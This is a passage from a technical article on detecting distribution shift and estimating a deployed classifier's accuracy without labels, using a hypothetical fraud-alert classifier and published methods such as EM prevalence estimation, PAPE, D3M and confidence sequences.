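The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, but the equations must have a single solution, which they don't if the classifier can't tell two of the classes apart. Every class that occurs today must also appear in the reference data. Most importantly, the inputs in each class must look the same as before. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider this assumption reasonable when the class causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Lipton and colleagues warn that it fails when something unobserved affects both the class and the inputs. It is also doubtful for fraud, because fraudsters can choose what their payments look like.

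### Estimating prevalence from the scores

The formula uses only whether each case raised an alert. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. Their method starts from the old prevalence and repeats two steps. It adjusts every score to the current estimate of prevalence, and then takes the average adjusted score as the new estimate. The adjustment follows from Bayes' theorem:

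adjusted score = a × score / (a × score + b × (1 − score)).

Here a is the estimated share of positives divided by the old share, and b is the same ratio for negatives. The procedure is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which searches for the values that make the observed data most likely.

Suppose positives have become rarer and each case's score is the old share of positives in its band (0.1%, 1.2% or 28.8%). The scores initially average 0.89%. Adjusting them to a prevalence of 0.89% lowers the average to 0.80%, and repeating the adjustment with each new average eventually lowers it to 0.49%, which matches the formula's result.

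Saerens and colleagues tested both approaches on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. They then changed the share of one class in test sets of 1,000 cases. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share | Iterative method | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
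| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

When the true prevalence was 10%, adjusting the scores with the iterative prevalence estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, but the estimate was 4.7 percentage points too high. An error of that size would make the estimate useless at a prevalence of 1%, which is far lower than any tested here.

Saerens and colleagues also provide a likelihood-ratio test for whether prevalence has changed. It was significant in all ten runs at every prevalence other than 50%, and in none when prevalence stayed at 50%. Like their prevalence estimate, the test assumes that cases within each class look the same as before, so it can also be significant when prevalence is unchanged but positives have changed to evade the classifier.

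The iterative method needs well-calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which needs a weaker form of calibration. LEIP first assigns the most confidently scored cases to their most likely class and counts the cases in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases one at a time, from most to least confident, adjusting each case's scores to the class shares so far, assigning the most likely class and updating the shares. Finally, it uses the resulting shares to adjust every case again.

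Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after artificially changing the class shares. The table gives the mean squared error in the ratio of new to old class shares for large changes on CIFAR-10. For these results, they used 2,500 labelled images to calibrate the scores with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales the scores and corrects each class separately.

| Method | Without calibration | With calibration |
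|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix (regularised) | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |
| Iterative method | 0.0141 | 0.0032 |
| LEIP | 0.0126 | 0.0021 |

The paper concludes that LEIP consistently outperforms the iterative method, but on MNIST LEIP did slightly worse in all nine comparisons that used ordinary temperature scaling.

LEIP also seems poorly suited to cases where positives are rare. Suppose the invented classifier gave each case a score equal to the share of positives in its band. No score would exceed 29%, so the most likely class would be negative for every case, and LEIP would estimate a prevalence of zero.

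All of these methods can return a plausible prevalence when something else has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested several prevalence estimators, including the iterative one. Many handled changes in prevalence well, but all became markedly less accurate once the examples within each class looked different from before.

### The mixture test

If the inputs within each class are distributed as before, any change in the overall inputs must come from a change in prevalence, as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that each class then also keeps its old score distribution under any fixed scoring method. Today's score histogram must therefore be a mixture of the old positive and negative histograms. The operator finds the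 prevalence that gives the best-fitting mixture and checks whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. If they are, a change in prevalence alone can't explain them. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar check, which reweights the labelled reference cases to the estimated class shares and compares them with today's cases.

The test needs at least three score bands. With only two, alert and no alert, any alert rate between 2% and 80% fits some prevalence exactly for the invented classifier, so the formula almost never looks wrong. With a third band, a single prevalence has to fit two independent proportions, so the mixture can fail to match the data.

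The test also requires the past score distribution of positives below the threshold, so the labels have to come from the pre-deployment test set or a random sample of all cases, not from investigated alerts.

If the mix of cases has changed, the operator first needs to reweight the reference histograms. Prevalence may also have changed in some groups but not others, for example if a disease becomes more common only among older patients. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows for this by assuming only that positives and negatives within each group look the same as before. Under this assumption, the operator can run the mixture test separately for each group.

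Real data rarely fit a mixture perfectly, and with large samples the mixture test, like other tests, can reject the fit because of harmless differences. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) offers an estimator designed to remain useful when the fit is imperfect.

### When alerts fall

The formula gives an estimated prevalence of 0.49% whether positives have become rarer or have started to evade the hypothetical classifier. The table compares one case of rarer positives with two cases of evasion.

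| | Reference | Fewer positives | 400 positives slip to the middle band | 400 positives sink to the low band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 89,200 | 89,610 | 89,200 | 89,600 |
| Middle band | 8,020 | 8,010 | 8,420 | 8,020 |
| High band (alerts) | 2,780 | 2,380 | 2,380 | 2,380 |
| Estimated prevalence | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| True prevalence | 1% | 0.49% | 1% | 1% |
| Missed cases | 200 | 97 | 600 | 600 |

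If the positives move into the middle band, that band holds 8,420 cases instead of the 8,010 that the mixture predicts. If cases are independent, this count has a standard deviation of about 86, so the excess is nearly 5 standard deviations and the mixture test fails. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) use a similar signal. Their algorithm, MD3, counts the cases in the region where a classifier is uncertain, and they report that it performs about as well as a detector that has all the labels.

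The test could also have failed without evasion, if positives became rarer while an unrelated group of negatives moved up to the middle band. Checking what the extra middle-band cases have in common may help to tell which happened.

If the positives fall into the low band, the middle band holds 8,020 cases instead of the predicted 8,010. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation. It would reach two standard deviations only after nearly ten months of daily counts, and only if the negatives kept exactly the same score distribution throughout.

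More data wouldn't help if the evading positives scored exactly like negatives. Suppose 513 of the 1,000 positives score this way. About 10 of them still raise alerts, the same 2% rate as for negatives. The other 487 positives raise 390 alerts and the negatives raise 1,980, for a total of 2,380. Sensitivity has halved to 40%, but every score band holds as many cases as it would if those 513 positives had been negatives.

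Evasion may still be visible in the inputs, for example as a sudden increase in small payments to one shop. If the inputs look the same too, the operator can't distinguish evasion from lower prevalence without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the same point about changes that affect only the relationship between inputs and labels. The labelled cases need to include some that raised no alert.

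### When alerts double

A rise in alerts can be just as ambiguous. Pinto and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose fraud scores change before any labels arrive. If the cause is a popular sale item, the shop may want a less strict model to reduce false alarms. If it is a fraud attack, the shop may want a stricter one. If a data field has stopped arriving, the shop needs a software fix.

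Suppose the hypothetical classifier's results on known-answer inputs are normal, and so are its data fields, but its alerts double to 5,560 a day. The increase could come from an attack that resembles past fraud, or from a harmless event, such as a sale that makes genuine payments look suspicious.

| | Attack | Harmless novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.6% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4.8% |
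| True alerts | 3,651 | 800 |
| False alerts | 1,909 | 4,760 |
| Missed cases | 913 | 200 |
| Precision | 66% | 14% |

The formula estimates a prevalence of 4.6% in both situations. Whether the mixture test can separate them depends on how the novel cases score. If 2,780 negatives move from the low band to the high one, the middle band stays at 8,020. An attack would put 8,091 cases there, less than one standard deviation more, so the test can't distinguish the harmless novelty from an attack. If the sale also moves 1,000 negatives from the low band to the middle one, the middle band grows to 9,020 and the counts clearly fail the test.

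Triggers can help explain a rise in alerts. Alerts about one popular product from many long-standing customers suggest a sale, while alerts that share a few new devices or delivery addresses suggest an attack. Investigators can find the cause much faster than when alerts fall, because the extra cases are already in their queue. Of 20 randomly chosen alerts, about 13 would be fraudulent in an attack and about 3 after a harmless change.

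### Miscalibration as a symptom

Miscalibration, where scores no longer match the observed frequency of positives, is more often a result of one of the other changes than the cause of the change in alerts. A fall in prevalence, for example, makes the scores too high even though the classifier works exactly as before.

Evasion can produce nearly the same error among the alerts as a drop in prevalence. The share of positives in the hypothetical classifier's high band falls to 16% when positives become rarer and to 17% when evasion moves 400 positives to the low band. The share of positives in the low band is 0.05% after the drop in prevalence and 0.56% after the evasion, but nobody investigates the low-band cases, so this difference goes unseen.

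Data faults can also cause miscalibration. When a failed lookup records active subscribers of a music service as inactive, a score based on zero activity no longer corresponds to the same probability as before. Miscalibration is a separate cause mainly when the scoring step itself has changed, for example because a release broke the calibration. Scoring known-answer inputs should reveal such a change.

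Correcting the scores without finding the cause can make matters worse. Suppose the operator lowers every score to suit a prevalence of 0.49% when the positives have learned to evade the classifier. If the threshold stays the same, even fewer cases raise alerts, and the classifier misses more positives.

### When the population and the data change together

Several causes can act at once. In the music service example, Leest and colleagues combined a real drop in listening with a failed lookup that recorded zeros. An F1 estimate that assumed only the subscribers had changed was off by 0.11, and one that assumed only the data had changed was off by 0.36. An estimate that assumed nothing had changed was off by only 0.06.

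Counterfactual model testing estimates a model's current performance by reproducing both the system fault and the population change on labelled reference cases. If a lookup now fails for half of all cases, testers replace the affected fields with the same default values in a random half of the reference cases. They then reweight the reference cases to match today's population, using only data that the fault hasn't affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels. Repeating the test with one fault removed estimates how much repairing it would help.

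Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated faults. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score when the fault was missing data. "Benchmark" is an average over 12 datasets from TableShift, a public collection.

| Changes in the estimate | Benchmark | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.029 |
| Population only (ordinary reweighting) | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
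| Data faults only | 0.040 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| Both | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.034 |

Compared with assuming no change, including both changes reduced the error by about 40% on the benchmark and the music data. On loan defaults, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1, although including both changes gave the best estimate of accuracy.

When Leest and colleagues simulated a 12-week deployment of the music model with five data faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, the lookup of user profiles failed for a substantial share of cases, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment mapping would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing an outdated record of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in sensitivity outweighed the gain in precision.

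In most of these experiments, the method was given the exact faults that had occurred. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The injected faults had not caused the drop, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what did. Subscribers with similar inputs may have become more likely to leave, a change that reweighting on inputs cannot reproduce.

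Even with full labels, how much of a change is attributed to each cause may depend on the order in which the causes are counted. If prevalence and sensitivity both halve for the invented classifier, its true alerts fall from 800 to 200. Counting the change in prevalence first attributes 400 of the lost alerts to prevalence and 200 to sensitivity. Counting sensitivity first reverses those numbers. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) finds the same dependence on order when prevalence and the classes change together, and its estimate falls between the results of the two orderings.

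### Causes, signs and look-alikes

| Cause | Visible signs | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model, threshold or settings | Known-answer inputs get different scores, often from the day of a release | A change in traffic that coincides with a release, if nobody reruns the inputs |
| Fault in the data feed | More missing fields, or fewer cases scored than received, often for one route or customer | Customers who really do behave differently, if defaults replace missing values |
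| Input shift | Group sizes change, and the reweighted reference period reproduces today's alerts | A data fault that assigns cases to the wrong group |
| Prevalence shift | Known-answer inputs pass, and today's scores fit a mixture of the old histograms | Positives that now score like negatives, or negatives that now score like positives |
| Behavioural change among positives | Alerts fall while the middle band grows, and the mixture test fails | Fewer positives, if the evading ones sink to the low band |
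| Behavioural change among negatives | Alerts rise, often for one trigger, and few prove true | An attack, until investigators check the alerts |

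## Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who has narrowed down the cause of a change still needs to know how much accuracy the classifier has lost. Several methods estimate the loss from inputs and scores alone. Each assumes that some relationship from the reference period still holds, such as the share of positives at each score, and its estimate can be badly wrong if that relationship has changed.

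### Adding up expected errors

A calibrated score gives the chance that the classifier is wrong about a case. An alert with a calibrated score of 0.30 has a 70% chance of being false. A case below the threshold with a calibrated score of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being a missed positive. Confidence-based performance estimation adds these chances up:

expected true alerts = sum of the calibrated scores of all alerts

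expected missed cases = sum of the calibrated scores of all other cases

estimated sensitivity = expected true alerts / (expected true alerts + expected missed cases).

The operator learns the calibration from labelled reference cases, which must include some that raised no alert. In the invented classifier's reference period, positives make up 28.8% of the high band, 1.25% of the middle band and 0.11% of the low band. Multiplying these shares by the reference counts gives 800 true alerts and 200 missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%, which matches the true value.

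Białek and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the scores are perfectly calibrated for current cases. If they aren't, the error in an estimate of accuracy (the share of all cases the classifier gets right) is at most the average calibration error. But the operator has labels only for the reference period, and scores that were calibrated then may no longer be.

### Correcting the calibration for a new mix of cases

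An input shift can make the calibration wrong even if each kind of case is as likely to be positive as before. In the invented example, payments from new devices raise 834 of the 2,780 alerts. Suppose 400 of these are fraudulent (48%), as are 400 of the other 1,946 (21%). If new-device payments fall from 10,000 to 3,500 a day, their alerts fall to 35% of the former number and the other alerts grow by a factor of 1.072. The expected number of true alerts is then 0.35 × 400 + 1.072 × 400, or about 569 out of 2,378 (24%), but the estimate from the old calibration would still be 28.8%.

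Białek and colleagues designed a version that corrects for this, which they call PAPE. It has four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell reference cases from today's cases, and use its output to give more weight to reference cases that resemble today's.
2. Calibrate the scores again on the labelled reference cases, using these weights.
3. Apply the new calibration to today's scores.
4. Add up the expected errors as before.

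Importance weighting, an older method, applies the same weights to the reference cases and calculates the classifier's accuracy on them. It does not use today's scores.

The reweighted version assumes that P(Y | X), the chance of being positive given the inputs, has not changed. It also needs a reference period that contains every kind of case that occurs today. A pure prevalence shift usually violates the first assumption, because when fraud becomes rarer, a payment with the same features is less likely to be fraudulent. If the operator has good reason to think that only prevalence has changed, adjusting the scores to the estimated prevalence is more suitable.

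### An estimate of 77% when the truth is 40%

Suppose fraudsters learn to make their payments look ordinary, and 400 of the hypothetical classifier's positives move from the high band to the low one. The low, middle and high bands now hold 89,600, 8,020 and 2,380 cases. The operator multiplies each count by that band's old share of positives and gets about 100 positives in the low band, 100 in the middle and 685 in the high. Estimated sensitivity is 685 / 885, or 77%.

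| | Before the change | Estimate after the change | Truth after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,000 | 885 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 800 | 685 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 77% | 40% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

The method assumes that the 400 lost alerts were true and false in the old proportions, although all of them were true. It also treats the 400 cases that moved to the low band as almost certainly negative, because low-band cases used to be. If all 800 detected positives moved to the low band, no positive would raise an alert, but the method would still estimate sensitivity at 74%.

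If fraud had become rarer instead, the bands would hold almost the same numbers and the estimate would again be 77%. That would be close to the true sensitivity of 80%, but only because a prevalence shift doesn't change sensitivity. The estimated precision would be wrong in both situations.

Reweighting doesn't help here because the evading payments now have the same inputs as ordinary payments, and nearly all the labelled reference cases with those inputs are genuine.

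The guarantee about calibration error still holds, but it offers little protection when positives are rare. The average calibration error in this example is only 0.7 percentage points, because most cases are in the low band, where the old share is off by less than half a point. Estimated accuracy is therefore also off by 0.7 points, but estimated sensitivity is off by 37 points. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that never raised an alert would be correct in about 99% of cases.

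### A cut-off on confidence

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't need calibrated scores. In the version that Białek and colleagues tested, a case's confidence is the larger of its score and one minus its score, so scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both give a confidence of 95%. The operator sets a cut-off so that the share of labelled reference cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If that accuracy was 90%, then 90% of the reference cases are above the cut-off. If only 84% of today's cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

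The method assumes that confidence falls as accuracy falls. This is plausible when inputs become blurred or unfamiliar and the classifier becomes less confident. The assumption fails when the classifier is confidently wrong, as it is about positives whose scores have fallen into the low band.

In the invented example, accuracy was 97.8%. If the 97,220 cases in the low and middle bands are the most confident, the cut-off falls inside the high band, with 600 alerts above it. After the 400 positives drop out of the high band, the low and middle bands hold 97,620 cases. If the lost alerts came evenly from across the high band, about 514 of the remaining alerts are still above the cut-off. The estimate rises to 98.1%, although true accuracy has fallen to 97.4%.

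A related method, difference of confidence, measures how much average confidence has changed. The operator draws many artificially shifted samples from the reference data and fits a straight line relating the change in confidence to the change in accuracy. The operator then uses this line to estimate today's change in accuracy from today's change in confidence.

### A comparison on census data

Białek and colleagues compared these methods on US census data. They used five prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job, in each of the 50 states. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the labelled reference period, and estimated each model's performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After excluding some cases, they had 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,675 batches.

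They divided each error by the amount the metric typically varies between batches by chance. On this scale, assuming no change would give an average error of about 0.8 if performance were stable. The table shows the average scaled errors for accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and sensitivity) and AUROC (which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives).

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
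|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Confidence-based estimation | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Confidence-based, reweighted | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last three methods did much better than assuming no change, and the reweighted version came close to the best result that random variation allows. It only slightly outperformed importance weighting, a much older method. Average thresholded confidence was designed to estimate accuracy, but it barely beat assuming no change on that metric and did worse than assuming no change on the other two.

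Averages can hide occasional large errors. Białek and colleagues also report the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. For F1, it was 2.12 for ordinary confidence-based estimation and 1.34 for the reweighted version, a wider gap than the one between their average errors. The wider gap matters more to an operator who mainly wants to catch the few weeks when a classifier fails badly.

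NannyML sells model monitoring and developed both confidence-based methods, so an independent replication would be valuable. The test also provides little evidence about rare positives, because having a job is common and the study excluded models that had not correctly identified a single positive in the reference period (an F1 of zero).

In a further test on one California dataset, all the methods did worse on smaller batches, and importance weighting declined the most. An operator who wants separate estimates for each region may have to wait several days to collect enough cases.

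### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for cases on which models disagree even though they fit the same training data about equally well. Such models mostly agree on familiar cases, where the training data constrain their predictions, but they can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. If disagreement rises after deployment, the classifier is probably receiving more cases for which its training is a poor guide.

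Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). Training a new set of models for every batch would be slow, so D3M builds the alternatives into the classifier.

During training, developers give a neural network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over outputs for each case rather than one fixed output. The average output is the classifier's prediction, and random draws from the distribution act as the predictions of slightly different models.

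The calibration stage requires no labels. The developers draw a batch of reference cases that the network did not train on. They generate 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch, calculate how often each set differs from the classifier's own predictions, and keep the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high the maximum usually gets when nothing has changed.

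After deployment, the monitor calculates the same maximum for each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the reference values (or the top 5%, for a stricter test). The operator doesn't need to keep the training data, which may help when those data are private. However, D3M doesn't estimate how much accuracy the classifier has lost. It also requires a particular kind of neural network, so an operator can't simply add it to a classifier bought from someone else.

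Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which they knew the shift lowered accuracy. The tasks were predicting heart disease at hospitals that had not supplied training data, classifying new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and detecting cancer in tissue slides from a different hospital. The table gives the share of batches on which D3M raised an alarm.

| Cases in a batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
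|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the same shifts 46%, 12% and 87% of the time. A domain classifier detected the heart disease shift 98% of the time, more often than D3M, but detected the change in photographs only 4% of the time. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that trains new models for each batch, detected the three shifts 82%, 83% and 96% of the time.

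These detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the settings that best detected the known shift while keeping false alarms low. An operator can check false alarms in advance but can't tune the monitor to a shift that hasn't happened. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded any run with a false alarm rate of 10% or more on unshifted data and retrained until they had ten acceptable runs. Even among these, the detection rate on batches of 50 heart patients typically varied by 33 percentage points from run to run.

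The D3M paper reports a test for false alarms on hospital records, but it doesn't list separate false alarm rates for the three datasets. The model in this test predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using data from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Trained on records from before 2018, it lost little or no accuracy over the next four years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. A second model, trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, lost accuracy when tested on groups that included more and more patients over 85. D3M and all the other methods detected this drop.

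The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input is the same as during training. The alternative models learned from the old labels, so if fraudsters copy ordinary payments closely, the models can all misclassify the fraudulent payments as genuine. Small batches are also a problem when positives are rare. A batch of 200 of the invented classifier's cases contains about two positives, and on average less than one of the 400 that sank.

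D3M can also miss a drop in accuracy when the correct labels stay the same. This happens if the alternative models already disagree more on reference cases than on new ones, because the maximum disagreement then doesn't rise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of an alarm is then roughly no higher than the false alarm rate, however many cases arrive. A more accurate original classifier makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives can fit the reference data equally well.

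### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

Most of these methods compare batches, so the operator has to decide how many cases to wait for before checking. Checking after every case would reveal a problem sooner, but each extra check adds to the chance of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction would limit that chance, but it would be stricter than necessary because successive checks use almost the same data and usually give the same result.

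A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, however long the series runs. The operator can therefore check the interval after every case and stop at any time.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets that the classifier's error rate is higher than some proposed value, at odds that would be fair if that value were right. If it is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach that level, the proposed error rate is probably too low, and the operator rules it out. The lowest error rate not yet ruled out is the lower bound of the sequence.

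Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor a classifier when labels do arrive, even if late. They calculate an upper bound on the error rate in the reference period and update a lower bound on the current error rate as each new label comes in. The monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the reference error rate + tolerance.

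The tolerance is the increase the operator will accept, such as 5 percentage points. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, including one that keeps changing.

The monitor does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on altered ones. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, though a person would see this as the mildest change. Other alterations, such as some kinds of blurring, were easy to see but did not consistently raise the error rate beyond the tolerance.

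If the error rate changes over time, the lower bound applies to its average since monitoring began, so a long healthy period can delay an alarm. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% for 90 days and 20% afterwards, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average doesn't reach 15% for another 90 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false alarm probability of each test. With one new test a day, a δ of about 0.27% guarantees an average of at least a year to a false alarm.

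### Predicting the classifier's errors

Amoukou and colleagues adapted this method to work without labels by replacing the true errors with predicted ones. They train a second model on labelled reference cases to predict the size of the classifier's error on each case. This may be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to learn which kinds of case the classifier handles badly.

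Predictions of the size of a model's errors are usually poor. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, home loans and a health survey, the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error size (an R-squared below 0.3). Amoukou and colleagues therefore use the predictions only to separate cases with likely high errors from the rest, rather than adding up the predicted errors.

The method uses the labelled reference cases to set two cut-offs, one for what counts as a high error and one for how large a predicted error must be to flag a case. It tries many pairs of cut-offs, discards any for which 20% or more of the flagged cases have low errors, and picks the remaining pair that flags the largest share of the high-error cases. Even with the weak error predictors, the share of high-error cases flagged was between 40% and 90%, and it stayed in that range after the data shifted.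 The share of flags that were wrong stayed below 25% in nearly all the shifted datasets, though in some it reached 40%.

After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags. Suppose that in the reference period it correctly flags 5% of all cases as having high errors and wrongly flags another 1%. If it later flags 9%, subtracting the 1 percentage point expected to be wrong gives a lower bound of 8% for the share of cases that now have high errors. A confidence sequence allows for chance variation in these numbers.

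The alarm has two versions. The cautious version compares the 8% with the share of all reference cases that had high errors. If the monitor catches only half of high errors, that share was 10%, so this version raises no alarm until the flagged high errors have doubled. The sensitive version compares the 8% with the 5% that the monitor correctly flagged before, so it can raise an alarm much sooner. The main results use the sensitive version. The cautious version gave fewer false alarms but missed every shift in the house price data.

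The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases don't make up a larger share of all cases than they did in the reference period. If that share grows, harmless cases that merely look difficult could set off the alarm. In experiments where they had the true labels, Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of the shifts. In the other half, the share of wrongly flagged cases rose slightly, often by less than 1 percentage point.

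An increase of that size may not matter for a classifier that makes many errors. But for the invented classifier, 1 percentage point is 1,000 cases a day, the same as its daily number of positives. Halving its sensitivity adds only 400 errors a day, or 0.4 points.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts. They left some groups out of the training data so that the classifier would be weak on them, then gradually brought those groups back. The sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they used the average predicted error instead, they detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. These tests suited the method, because the researchers appear to have removed the groups only from the classifier's training data, which would have let the error predictor learn in advance where the classifier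 was weak.

They also tested the method on natural differences in census data. They trained an income classifier for each state on 2014 data and applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the shifts the method missed may not have mattered much.

In a separate comparison on the health survey, Detectron detected more shifts than the error predictor but raised many more false alarms. With 3,500 cases, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, and 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor detected 67%, and 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on 100 cases in which nothing had shifted. A test that allows for ordinary variation shouldn't raise this many false alarms, so the way Detectron was set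 up may be partly responsible.

The assumption about wrong flags protects only against false alarms, and nothing guarantees that the monitor will detect a harmful change. If positives start to resemble the easiest negatives, the error predictor will predict low errors for them, just as the classifier gives them low scores.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without assuming something about how the world has changed. For any classifier and any distribution of inputs, each case's true category could match the classifier's decision with probability *a*, where *a* is any number between 0 and 1. The classifier's accuracy would then be *a*, but the inputs, scores and alerts would be the same whatever *a* is.

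If the scores, alert volumes and trigger patterns are the same, a method that sees only these must give the same estimate, *e*, whatever the true accuracy is. The estimate is wrong by *e* if the true accuracy is 0, and by 1 − *e* if it is 1. At least one of these errors is 0.5 or more, so no such method can guarantee an error below 50 percentage points. Labelled reference cases help only if the operator assumes that they still indicate how the classifier performs now. Deng's proof about automated bank decisions uses the same kind of argument.

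An assumption can narrow the range of possible sensitivities. Suppose investigators check all 2,380 of the invented classifier's alerts and confirm 400 positives. The other 97,620 cases could contain any number of positives, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%. If the operator knows from another source that prevalence is at most 1%, then at most 1,000 of the 100,000 cases are positive. The classifier therefore missed at most 600, and its sensitivity is at least 40%. If prevalence is known to be exactly 1%, sensitivity is exactly 40%.

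The table lists what each method takes for granted and an example of a change that would mislead it.

| Method | What it assumes | A change that misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based estimation | Each score means the same chance of being positive as before | Fraud becomes rarer, so precision falls unnoticed |
| Confidence-based, reweighted | Each input means the same chance of being positive as before | Fraudsters copy ordinary payments |
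| Average thresholded confidence | Confidence falls in step with accuracy | The classifier becomes confidently wrong |
| D3M | The correct label for each input is the same as before | A kind of payment that used to be genuine becomes fraudulent |
| Error predictors | Wrongly flagged cases are no more common than before | Harmless but unusual payments become common and set off a false alarm |

### Whether real changes meet the assumptions

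Supporters accept that these methods need assumptions, but argue that many real changes meet them well enough. Amoukou and colleagues, for example, claim only that violations of their assumption are small in realistic settings.

The census results support this argument for one kind of change, a shift in the mix of people. That mix varied from batch to batch between 2016 and 2018, while the link between people's circumstances and their employment or income probably changed little. Under those conditions, reweighting cut the average error in estimated F1 by almost two-thirds compared with assuming no change. The hospital results also suggest that D3M can go years without raising an alarm while a model keeps working.

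Podkopaev and Ramdas are more sceptical, calling the usual assumptions about shifts unverifiable and often unrealistic. For instance, a new strain can change a disease's prevalence and symptoms at the same time, which violates the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

The experiments also leave out the changes that most worry a fraud team. Nobody in the census data was trying to fool the classifier, and none of these studies tested a broken data feed. Leest and colleagues did simulate broken feeds, but the drop in performance their method missed came from a change they had not injected. These methods therefore best suit a classifier whose system checks have found no faults and whose subjects have little reason or ability to change their behaviour in response to it.

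Confirmed alerts provide a partial check on any confidence-based estimate. After the scores of the 400 positives drop, the method predicts 685 true alerts a day, but investigators who check every alert find 400. Chance would typically shift the daily count by about 22, so one day's results show that the old calibration no longer holds. Telling whether fraudsters are evading the classifier or fraud has become rarer requires labels for some of the cases that raised no alert.

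## Checking calibration and missed cases with a small labelled sample

For the hypothetical classifier, about 2,000 labels from below the threshold are enough to tell whether positives have become rarer or the classifier has started to miss more of them. Its investigators check more alerts than that in a day. How well the check works depends on which cases the operator picks and how carefully reviewers label them.

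### Why labelling alerts is not enough

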